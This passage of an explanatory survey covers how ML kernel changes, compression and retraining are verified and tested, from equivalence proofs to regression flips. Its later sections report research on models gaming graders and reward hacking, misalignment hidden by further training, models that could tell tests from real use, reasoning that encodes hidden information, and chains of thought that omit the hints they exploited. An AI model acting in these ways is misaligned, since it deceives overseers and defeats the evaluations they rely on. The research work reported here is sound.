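The two sides are equal because subtracting M divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The fast kernel starts before M has been computed, so it keeps a running maximum and corrects its partial sum whenever the maximum changes. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that runs both kernels on symbols and then determines whether the resulting formulas are equal. Volta took less than three minutes on every kernel tested. It works only if tensor sizes are fixed and the kernel's branches don't depend on the data.

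In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write Lean proofs that a kernel matches a reference version written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. People review the formal definitions of the processor's operations once, before any kernel is submitted, and Lean checks everything the agents write. The method verified nine of the ten kernels sampled from widely used software for running language models.

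The tenth had a data race, in which the result can depend on which of two threads reaches a piece of memory first. A test can easily miss this error because the threads may run in a harmless order on the test machine. LARK has to prove that a kernel has no data races before it can prove anything about the kernel's results.

### Rounding and tolerances

Except for Emerge's comparisons of running programs, these checks treat numbers as exact, although processors round them. Driscoll and colleagues note that an optimised kernel almost never matches its reference bit for bit, because it usually does the arithmetic in a different order. A proof that uses exact numbers avoids false alarms about rounding but can miss real faults.

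In softmax, for example, if one of the scores is 100, the plain version has to compute `e¹⁰⁰`, about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The largest number in the usual 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the calculation overflows and the kernel can't return a valid probability. The fast version avoids this overflow by subtracting the largest score first. A proof that uses exact numbers correctly shows that the two formulas are equal, but it doesn't reveal that the plain kernel can overflow.

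Cano and colleagues describe a fault that such a proof would accept. Some training methods calculate the error from storing a number `x` in 16 bits by rounding `x` to 16 bits and subtracting the result from `x`. For `x = 0.1`, the difference is about 0.000024. When XLA merged these steps into one kernel, it skipped the rounding and calculated `x − x`, so it always got 0. With exact numbers, the rounding would change nothing and 0 would be correct.

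*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) proves kernels correct for rounded 32-bit numbers. It reports faulty kernels that pass both ordinary tests and proofs with exact numbers. Different processors may round functions such as `e^x` differently, so the proofs leave these functions unspecified. The proofs therefore hold for any version of these functions, but only if the kernel and its reference use the same version. Doing a kernel's additions in a new order also sometimes changes the rounding, and such a kernel can't be proved exactly equal to its reference. Many fast kernels would fail for this reason.

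Most engineers instead run both versions and allow a small difference between their outputs. Too strict a tolerance raises alarms over harmless rounding, and too loose a tolerance misses real errors. Cano and colleagues found that their early tests produced far more false alarms than bugs, partly because random inputs made a kernel take the square root of a negative number. In their experience, engineers start to ignore a tool when even 5% of its alarms are false, so they had to generate sensible inputs and imitate the chip's rounding in their reference program.

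Their tests have led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. Of the bugs that their automated searches found and engineers fixed, 43% were in the lowest-level code generation and 25% were in high-level simplifications and rewrites. TensorRight's proofs apply to that high-level part of XLA, so they would not have caught the code generation bugs, which were the largest group.

### Small differences and different answers

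Keeping numerical differences within a tolerance does not limit how much a model's text can change. Thinking Machines gave a language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most probable next token. The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct versions. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", and each choice became part of the input for everything that followed.

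The cause was batch size, which affects how the software groups its additions. When a server handles many requests at once, each processor core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each row among several cores. Running the same batch again gives the same result, but users can't control how many other people are using the server.

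Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the new kernels took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had done little to optimize them. The slowdown may be worthwhile during a check, even if it makes the kernels too slow for everyday use. If repeated runs of the old system always agree, any difference in the new system must come from the change.

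### When the weights change

Compression and retraining change the weights, so a validator can no longer treat them as unknowns that both versions share. It has to work with two sets of actual numbers. Someone also has to define what it means for two networks to behave alike. Write `f` for the old network and `g` for the new one. Researchers use two main definitions:

- **ε-equivalence:** for every input `x` in a chosen range, the outputs `f(x)` and `g(x)` differ by less than ε.
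- **Same-top-answer equivalence:** for every input in the range, the answer with the highest score in `f` also has the highest score in `g`.

Having the same top answer doesn't imply having close outputs, or vice versa. If the scores for two possible answers change from 2 and 1 to 200 and 1, the top answer stays the same, but the new outputs are far from the old ones. If the scores change from 1.01 and 1 to 1 and 1.01, the new outputs are close to the old ones, but the top answer is different.

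A network with a single neuron shows how a proof of ε-equivalence works. Let the input `x` be between 0 and 1, and let

`f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)` and `g(x) = max(0, 2x − 0.9)`.

The operation `max(0, …)`, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and is common in neural networks. Compression has changed one number from 1 to 0.9.

The simplest method finds the range of each network's output separately. If the old output is between 0 and 1 and the new output is between 0 and 1.1, the method can't rule out a gap of 1.1, because from the ranges alone, the old output could be 0 while the new one is 1.1.

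This bound is far too loose because it ignores that both networks receive the same `x`. Before the ReLU, the difference is `(2x − 0.9) − (2x − 1) = 0.1` for every `x`. Replacing negative numbers with 0 can reduce this difference but can't increase or reverse it, so the new output is always between 0 and 0.1 higher than the old one. *ReluDiff* (2020) turned this idea into a verifier that follows the difference layer by layer. Its experiments compared it with ReluVal and DeepPoly, tools designed for single networks, and allowed 30 minutes for each problem.

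A gap of at most 0.1 may still be too large. Suppose each network sounds an alarm when its output is above 0.5. The old network sounds the alarm when `x` is above 0.75, and the new one when `x` is above 0.7. At `x = 0.72`, the old output is 0.44 and the new one is 0.54. The proof that the outputs are close is valid, but the networks make different decisions for inputs between 0.7 and 0.75.

One solution is to require agreement only when the old network is confident. In the example, the networks can disagree only when the old output is between 0.4 and 0.5. An old output above 0.5 guarantees a new output above 0.5, and an old output of 0.4 or less guarantees a new output of at most 0.5. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) develops a form of equivalence based on confidence.

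### Why these proofs don't reach language models

Some procedures can always decide whether two ReLU networks are equivalent on a limited range of inputs, though they can take too long to be practical. No procedure can do this for programs in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether some input violates ε-equivalence is NP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves the same for same-top-answer equivalence. Deciding whether no such input exists is coNP-complete in both cases.

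In practice, anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running both networks on it, but no known method quickly finds or rules out a counterexample for every pair of networks. Each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs 0, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of these states, and it behaves differently under each. This is the worst case, and a good method can often handle many combinations at once, as the argument about the difference of 0.1 did.

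The networks in this field have been small. Each network in ACAS Xu, a standard test set for preventing aircraft collisions, has 300 ReLUs. Lu and colleagues describe a 2022 system for checking approximate equivalence that could handle only one or two layers of at most 2,000 neurons each. Two layers of that width have 4 million weights between them, and Llama-3.1-405B has about 100,000 times as many. Later verifiers may have handled larger networks, but the gap they would have to close is enormous. TrainVerify and Scalify have worked on large models, but they don't help here because they compare versions that share the same weights.

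Language models also lack a natural range of inputs. An aircraft system receives a few measurements, such as distance and speed, and an engineer can state the range of each. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, most of them gibberish. A proof that covered them all would establish much more than anyone needs, and one odd prompt could make the claim false. Developers who compress a language model therefore rely on tests to measure how often its answers change.

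### Proofs based on how a network works

A proof may be shorter if someone understands how the network gets its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, whose task was to find the largest number in a short list. They used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, to write compact proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy.

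The most direct proof is to run the model on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but soon takes too much computation. If a list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or almost 17 million.

Suppose an interpretability researcher finds that the model gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program could check that the larger number in each pair receives more weight, which takes at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons. It would then need to calculate how much the rest of the model could interfere. This might prove that the model is right on at least 90% of lists, even if its true accuracy is 99%.

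Nobody has to trust the explanation, because the guarantee holds only if the calculation confirms it. A wrong explanation leads to a weak or useless guarantee. Gross and colleagues found early evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs, and they could use the strength of the guarantee to judge how faithful an explanation was.

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation rarely accounts for every number in a network, and each part leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. The remainders may mostly cancel out when the model runs, but a proof has to cover the case in which they all shift the result towards a wrong answer. For instance, ten remainders of up to 0.01 each could add up to 0.1. The researchers suggest estimating the typical effect instead of the worst one, which would give up the certainty of a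 proof.

Their transformers had only one layer and left out two standard components of language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists further work by Wu et al. and Jaburi et al. on the method, and recommends compact proofs for comparing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations. That use doesn't require a proof about a complete language model.

Compact proofs could also help with retraining, because they guarantee a level of accuracy on a task without needing the old network as a reference. But an accuracy guarantee is weaker than a proof of equivalence. Two networks that are each right on 95% of inputs can still disagree on 10% of them if they get different inputs wrong.

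### When the answers are meant to change

Requiring the new model to stay close to the old one on all inputs is wrong for most retraining. If the old model writes working malware when asked, a new model that meets this requirement will do the same. A larger tolerance would allow the correction, but it would also allow equally large changes in every other answer.

A developer could instead require the two networks' outputs to be close only on inputs where the output should not change. In the one-neuron example, both networks output exactly 0 whenever `x` is at most 0.45, so a proof can show that the change does not affect outputs in this range.

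A proof can also allow changes in only one direction, as refinement does for compilers. In the example, the new output is never lower than the old one, so every input that set off the old alarm still sets off the new one, although the new alarm also sounds in some other cases. This would remain true if 0.9 became 0.5, even though the outputs would then differ by as much as 0.5. If the network was retrained to make the alarm more sensitive, this one-way property is much more useful than a small ε.

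The developer can also state a requirement for the new network alone, such as that the alarm must sound whenever `x` is above 0.72. The new network meets this requirement and the old one doesn't, so comparing the two would only hinder the check.

Similar requirements make sense for a language model. For example, the new model should still refuse every dangerous request that the old one refused. But a proof requires an exact boundary like `x = 0.72`, and "dangerous request" doesn't have one. A developer can create a boundary by listing 10,000 particular prompts. If both models give repeatable answers, running them on the whole list shows whether they agree on those prompts, without a proof. The result doesn't cover prompts missing from the list, even one that differs from a listed prompt by a single word.

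## Tests of language models before and after a change

A developer who runs two versions of a language model on the same prompts is doing a differential test. Unlike the programs that Csmith generates, most prompts have many acceptable answers, so the developer first has to choose what to compare.

One option is to ask questions with a single right answer and grade only the answer, not the rest of the response. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives typical rules. For a multiple-choice question, the grader checks only the chosen option. For a school mathematics problem, it checks the number after a final marker, or the last number if there is no marker. For a programming task, it runs the code on a set of tests and marks it wrong if it takes longer than five seconds.

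Developers can also state conditions that every acceptable answer must meet. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of cases, including earlier failures, that developers rerun whenever they change the model, the prompts or the documents the model draws on. The wording may change, but the new answers must not contain new factual errors, weaker refusals or more private data. Deciding whether a refusal has become weaker takes judgement, so a changed result is less conclusive than in a compiler test. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a changed result as a reason to inspect the case, not as proof of a fault.

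### Flips

A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two versions. Suppose two versions each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, yet 100 answers flip. Because the totals are equal, 50 answers must have got worse and 50 better:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy is 80% before and after the change, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the 50 questions that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, though a user who relied on one of those answers would notice. Researchers call these losses negative flips, but they calculate the rate in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all 1,000 questions, which gives 5%. *No Universal Signal* divides by the 800 questions the old version got right, which gives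 6.25%.

We can also use the number of flips to estimate how far accuracy could move by chance. If each of the 100 flips were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between gains and losses would be 20 or less about 95% of the time. A fall from 800 right answers to 790 would then be weak evidence that the new version is worse overall.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of compressing models by quantization on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one 8-bit method caused almost no flips.

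Rounding the weights teaches a model nothing, so it seems odd that the gains nearly cancel the losses. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options. The gap was usually smaller when the model was wrong, so a small disturbance could more easily swap their order. In one test, 4-bit compression of Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers became right by chance, which hid much of the damage.

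Replacing a model with a newer one also causes flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in many updates, such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2, with rates above 60% in the worst cases. Negative flips were more common when the new model improved less overall. Rates were also high for summaries, where even a slight fall in a continuous score counted as a loss. *MUSCLE* describes an added component, trained for compatibility with the old model, that reduced negative flips while keeping most of the improvement.

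### Separating the change from the noise

These older studies compared models that developers have since replaced, but many answers can still change in recent models with little effect on accuracy. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that choose from fixed options, for example whether one statement follows from another. They compressed the larger model to 4 bits and compared it with the original on 31,275 questions. The compressed model answered only six fewer questions correctly, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

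They also asked how many decisions would change without any compression. The table shows changed decisions out of 2,400, including changes from one wrong option to another:

| What changed | Model with 9 billion weights | Model with 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except a restart of the server | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| The software that runs the model | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| The number of requests in a batch | 8 | 15 |
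| The kernel for some layers | 10 | 14 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The effect of 4-bit compression is well above the noise, but that of 8-bit compression is sometimes harder to distinguish from it. One 8-bit version of the smaller model changed 21 decisions, while just restarting a 4-bit version changed 20. A tester who ran the old and new versions only once each could easily blame compression for differences that a restart would also have caused.

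Flips from compression are fairly predictable. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers. Compression changed 2.68% of one reward model's choices and lowered its accuracy by 0.34 points. In 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9% of the flips were on near-ties, where the original model's margin was less than twice the typical size of the compression noise. Testers can therefore concentrate on near-ties, but only if the compression works as intended. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that the margin located flips in image models that had kept their accuracy, but not in badly converted ones.

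Retraining has no equally reliable shortcut. *No Universal Signal* found no measurement taken while a model runs that predicts negative flips for every update. Retraining may also do more harm than compression. In a pilot study of text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) compared versions on inputs whose decision should have stayed the same. It raised 16 alarms over three successive updates, and only one of those alarms came from quantization.

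### A faulty test of ChatGPT

A flip between a right and a wrong answer is informative only if the test oracle, which decides whether answers are right, is correct. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In the original study, GPT-4 had to classify each of 500 numbers as prime or not prime. Its score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

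All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored 0%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers). The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The critics concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

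Chen and colleagues' revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. The March version did much better here than in the critics' test, probably because the composites were easier. The critics excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of these have such a factor, and many of those can be recognised as composite from their last digit. The two tests measured different skills, although both had correct answer keys.

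In the study's programming test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed these marks, the June version's share was 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The June version was better at programming but worse at following the instruction to produce only code. Someone who copies code from a chat window would prefer the June version, while software that runs the answer automatically would break. Whether the update was a regression therefore depends on whether formatting is part of the observable behaviour that the oracle checks.

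Chen and colleagues measured random variation in one of their tests. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. Two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so randomness explains only a small part of the change.

### Right once and right every time

Running each question once gives little evidence of how dependable an answer is. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with four variants of the same task. The team ran every prompt six times on 18 models.

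The usual score is the share of single runs that are right. Their stricter score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct runs. If c of the six runs on a prompt are right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is:

`C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)`

Here `C(c, 4)` is the number of ways to pick four runs out of c. If five of six runs are right, the chance is 5/15, or one in three, although the prompt's ordinary score is 83%. A family's score is the product of the chances for its four prompts.

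The five best models got 96% to 98% of single runs right but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. If every run had the same independent chance of success, about 97%, all 16 would succeed about 60% of the time. The actual score is higher because failures cluster on certain prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results.

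When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four similarly worded prompts, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time. A regression test with one fixed wording could easily miss such a fault. Models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, so a vote between models could have confirmed the wrong answer.

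The stricter score can show the difference between two versions more clearly. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the ordinary score rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the stricter score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. Neither score estimates how often a model fails in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model on a test panel had already failed.

### When software changes the conversation

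Sometimes the model stays the same but the information it receives changes. Companies use different request formats, so an application that switches between companies' models needs software to translate each request. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, built a checker for these translations, modelled on translation validation for compilers. It converts both requests into a common form and applies 27 rules to check that the speakers, their authority, the order of events, tool errors and other details are unchanged. The checker doesn't evaluate the model's answers, so it avoids the problem that many different answers can be acceptable.

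The check matters because a translated request can be valid and still omit something important. For example, when a tool fails and the application marks its result as an error, some translators drop the mark even though the receiving format supports it, so the model receives what looks like an ordinary result. In tests of this fault, two Gemini models did what the task required in all 30 runs with the mark and in none without it. In another test, a translator deleted an instruction that disabled a tool. One Gemini model refused to use the tool in all 11 cases before the deletion and in none after it.

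Liu and colleagues generated test requests and sent them through six configurations of translation software. Of 685 completed translations, 127 (18.5%) unnecessarily and without warning lost or altered information about the prompt, the speakers or the tools. The requests were artificial, so the share in real traffic may be quite different. In the four best-tested projects, the translators' own tests counted the altered output as correct for 26 of 41 kinds of change, much as LLVM's tests had accepted wrong optimisations because the author expected them.

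The checker missed 30 of the 125 faults that Liu and colleagues planted, and it raised false alarms on 2 of 100 harmless changes.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, independently each time. The chance that n tests all succeed is `(1 − p)ⁿ`. To get a 95% upper bound on p, one finds the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

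`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`, which gives `p ≈ 3/n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, this still allows up to 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or roughly 470 failures a day.

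Blagojevich and Sunderland found that some restarts changed none of their 2,400 decisions, and they report an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of changed decisions. Their bound is slightly higher than 3/2,400, or 0.125%, because they used an interval that leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent. Asking 100 questions 100 times each gives 10,000 results, but most of the repeats would add little, because Kelly and colleagues' models got some prompts right every time and others wrong every time. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it caught only 76%, the share of planted faults that Liu and colleagues' checker caught, the bound would rise to about 3.9/n.

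Test results apply only to inputs like those tested. If a model answers ten thousand school questions in English without a mistake, that result puts no upper limit on its error rate when it gives legal advice in Portuguese, or when an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail.

### Safe changes that combine badly

A compiler preserves a program's meaning if each of its passes does. Training does not offer a similar guarantee. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that two sets of data could be harmless separately but harmful together.

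Researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. After they trained an ordinary copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. This copy answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

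Training for equally long on the first 5,000 lists produced no German, so the extra training time wasn't the cause. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added lists resolved an ambiguity. In the first set, the number task and the name Michael always occurred together, so training could link German to either. It favoured the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The added lists showed the same task without the influence of German, which left the name as the better explanation.

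They describe this with a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name:

`L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))`

*P* is the number of lists from the German-speaking model, *N* is the number of added lists, and *q* measures how closely the added task matches the original, from 0 to 1. Training also tends to keep a model close to its starting point. This has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary examples of the task alone and *c* of the name alone, none of them showing the trait. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1, the 5,000 lists alone give an *L* of about 3%, and adding 100,000 lists raises it to 76%. Clarke and colleagues chose these values of *a* and *c* to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 76% to 72% is not independent evidence for the explanation.

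The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading rule, each paired with an instruction to do so. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile to people's interests), compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were harmless and paired with an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the gaming instruction but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

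These experiments used small models and specially constructed data, and they don't show how often such combinations arise by accident. Another model learned to answer in German without any added lists once it had 50,000 of the originals. Still, the experiments show that a developer can't establish that a dataset is safe by testing it in isolation. More generally, training data that passes a safety screen can still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

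Successive training steps can combine badly too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that became misaligned after training on insecure code. Researchers then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, and it gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the prompt resembled the earlier coding examples, it still gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions, so the second round of training had hidden much of the problem without removing it.

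A proof about a compiler pass covers every program the pass may receive, including programs that earlier passes have changed, while a test of a training step covers only the model and data used in that test. Developers therefore have to test the final model after all the changes, and again if they train it further. Anthropic notes in *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, for example, that it did not test whether its improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

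### If a model can tell a test from real use

The retrained GPT-4o behaved well in the standard test but badly when a prompt resembled its earlier training. A difference in wording was enough to change its behaviour, whether or not it could detect the test. A model that could detect tests would create the same problem on a larger scale.

Suppose such a model fails in one of every 100 real uses but never in a test. If it is used a million times a day, it will fail 10,000 times a day. After it passes 10,000 tests, the calculated limit would be 300 failures a day, and after ten million tests it would be less than one. More tests of the same kind lower the calculated limit without changing the real number of failures, because the tests no longer represent real use.

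Developers can make tests harder to tell apart from real use by running stored requests from real users through the old and new versions. This works well with single questions. It is harder with an agent that sends emails or changes files, because the developer has to simulate the consequences of each action, and the simulation may contain clues that it is a test.

Developers can also look for evidence inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature, a pattern of activity linked to misaligned behaviour, in models trained on different amounts of incorrect data. The feature became active when 5% of the data was incorrect, while the models still scored 0% on tests of misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached between 25% and 75%. A developer who compared this feature before and after training could have detected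 the change earlier than by testing the answers, but only if they already knew which feature to measure.

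## Can written reasoning serve as the code to be checked?

CompCert's proof and Necula's validator both compare one stage of a compiler's intermediate code with the next. If a language model's chain of thought could serve the same purpose as this code, a developer could check a changed model by checking the reasoning it writes before it answers.

Intermediate code is good evidence because the next pass works from it and nothing else. A comment in a source file is poor evidence, because the compiler ignores comments, and a comment can be wrong without affecting the program. A chain of thought lies somewhere between the two. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how a model M gets from a question x to an answer y in two steps:

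`c ~ M(· | x)`, then `y ~ M(· | x, c)`

The model first produces a chain of thought from the question, then produces the answer from both the question and the chain of thought. For the chain of thought to be intermediate code in the compiler's sense, the second step would have to use only the chain of thought. Because the model still has the question at that step, something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. The model also does a great deal of arithmetic between one word and the next, and it doesn't have to write any of it down.

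### Does the answer depend on the text?

Suppose a model computes 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and then 340 + 68 = 408. A tester can change 68 to 78 in the second step and let the model continue from there. If it answers 418, it used the written number. If it still answers 408, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the mistake or may never have relied on the text.

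According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models by shortening chains of thought, rewording them and inserting mistakes. They found that how much the answer depended on the text varied substantially from task to task. Rewording also helps detect hidden information, which Roger and Greenblatt showed models can encode in the wording of their reasoning. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the answer, the original wording carried something that a reader would have missed. A developer who wanted to use the text as intermediate code would have to repeat such tests for each kind of task and after each change to the model.

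Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking during programming tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that only satisfies the tests. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of one doesn't show that the model was honest.

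### Checking single steps in Lean

Some reasoning is precise enough for a proof assistant to check. *Safe* (2025) describes a system that turns individual steps of a mathematical argument into Lean statements. When the model transforms an inequality, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one becomes the goal. For example, a step from 2x + 3 > 7 to x > 2 becomes "if 2x + 3 > 7, then x > 2", which is easy to prove. If the model goes from x² > 4 to x > 2, no proof exists, because x could be −3.

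Lean's kernel can be trusted to check the proof, but a language model writes the statement being proved. The model might translate the faulty step as the true statement "if x is positive and x² > 4, then x > 2", and Lean would accept a proof of it. Trivet, the LLVM validator, avoids this danger because an ordinary program generates its theorems from code with a formal meaning. Natural language has no formal meaning, so nobody can prove the translation correct.

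*HERMES* (2025) adds two safeguards. The translated step must compile in Lean, which catches malformed statements but not wrong ones. A model then translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and a language model judges whether the result means the same as the original step. In the example, the back-translation would mention that x is positive, and the judge might detect that the original didn't. If the judge rejects a translation, the system can try again, up to a limit the user sets. A higher limit typically makes translations more accurate, but it also gives a faulty translation more chances to get past the judge.

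If a model translated each step of a 20-step argument correctly 95% of the time, independently, it would translate the whole argument correctly only about 36% of the time. The check may also skip some steps. The instructions in *Safe* let the model mark some steps as needing no check and others as beyond Lean's abilities, so part of the argument may be unexamined even when Lean finds no error.

Lean can also accept a proof of the right theorem that has little to do with what the model wrote. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) therefore has a language model judge whether the Lean proof takes the same logical steps as the written one, ignoring differences in wording and order, but this judgement is again unproved.

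One way to get real intermediate code is to have a program produce the answer. In Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues that Young describes, the language model translates the question into Python or Datalog, a language for logical rules, and ordinary software runs the result. The answer then depends only on the program, which an engineer can read, test or verify like any other. The model can still mistranslate the question. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, where translation into a program isn't feasible.

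For a mathematical question, it may not matter whether the model used the steps it wrote. If every step is valid, the answer is right however the model found it. For other decisions, it can matter. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a job applicant and writes that the post needs five years' experience and the applicant has three. If both statements are true and the conclusion follows from them, a check of the written steps would find nothing wrong, but the model might still have ignored the same shortfall in an applicant with a different name.

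### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought. They call the share of switches where it does the faithfulness rate.

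Anthropic's 2025 study gave reasoning models six kinds of hint and checked whether their chains of thought mentioned them. According to Young's summary, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of honest reasoning. Training that rewarded only the final result improved the rates a little and then stopped helping. When such training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

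Young repeated the design with more explicit hints on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In a second assessment, a program searched the text for keywords such as "professor", and three other models voted on the cases without a match. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only put the wrong answer first in the list.

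| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
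| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. A model can mention that opinion and then attribute its answer to its own analysis. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge assessing what the answer depended on may not. The overall rate was 69.7% by one method and 82.6% by the other. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh by Claude's judgement and first by the other method.

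The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the test oracle. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some switches may also have happened by chance, because Young ran each question without a hint only once and models can change their answers on a rerun. The hint that only reordered the options produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, so chance can't explain many more than that. But if 100 of the 650 switches in the table's first row happened by chance and had no acknowledgement, the true rate there would be about 42% instead of 35.5%.

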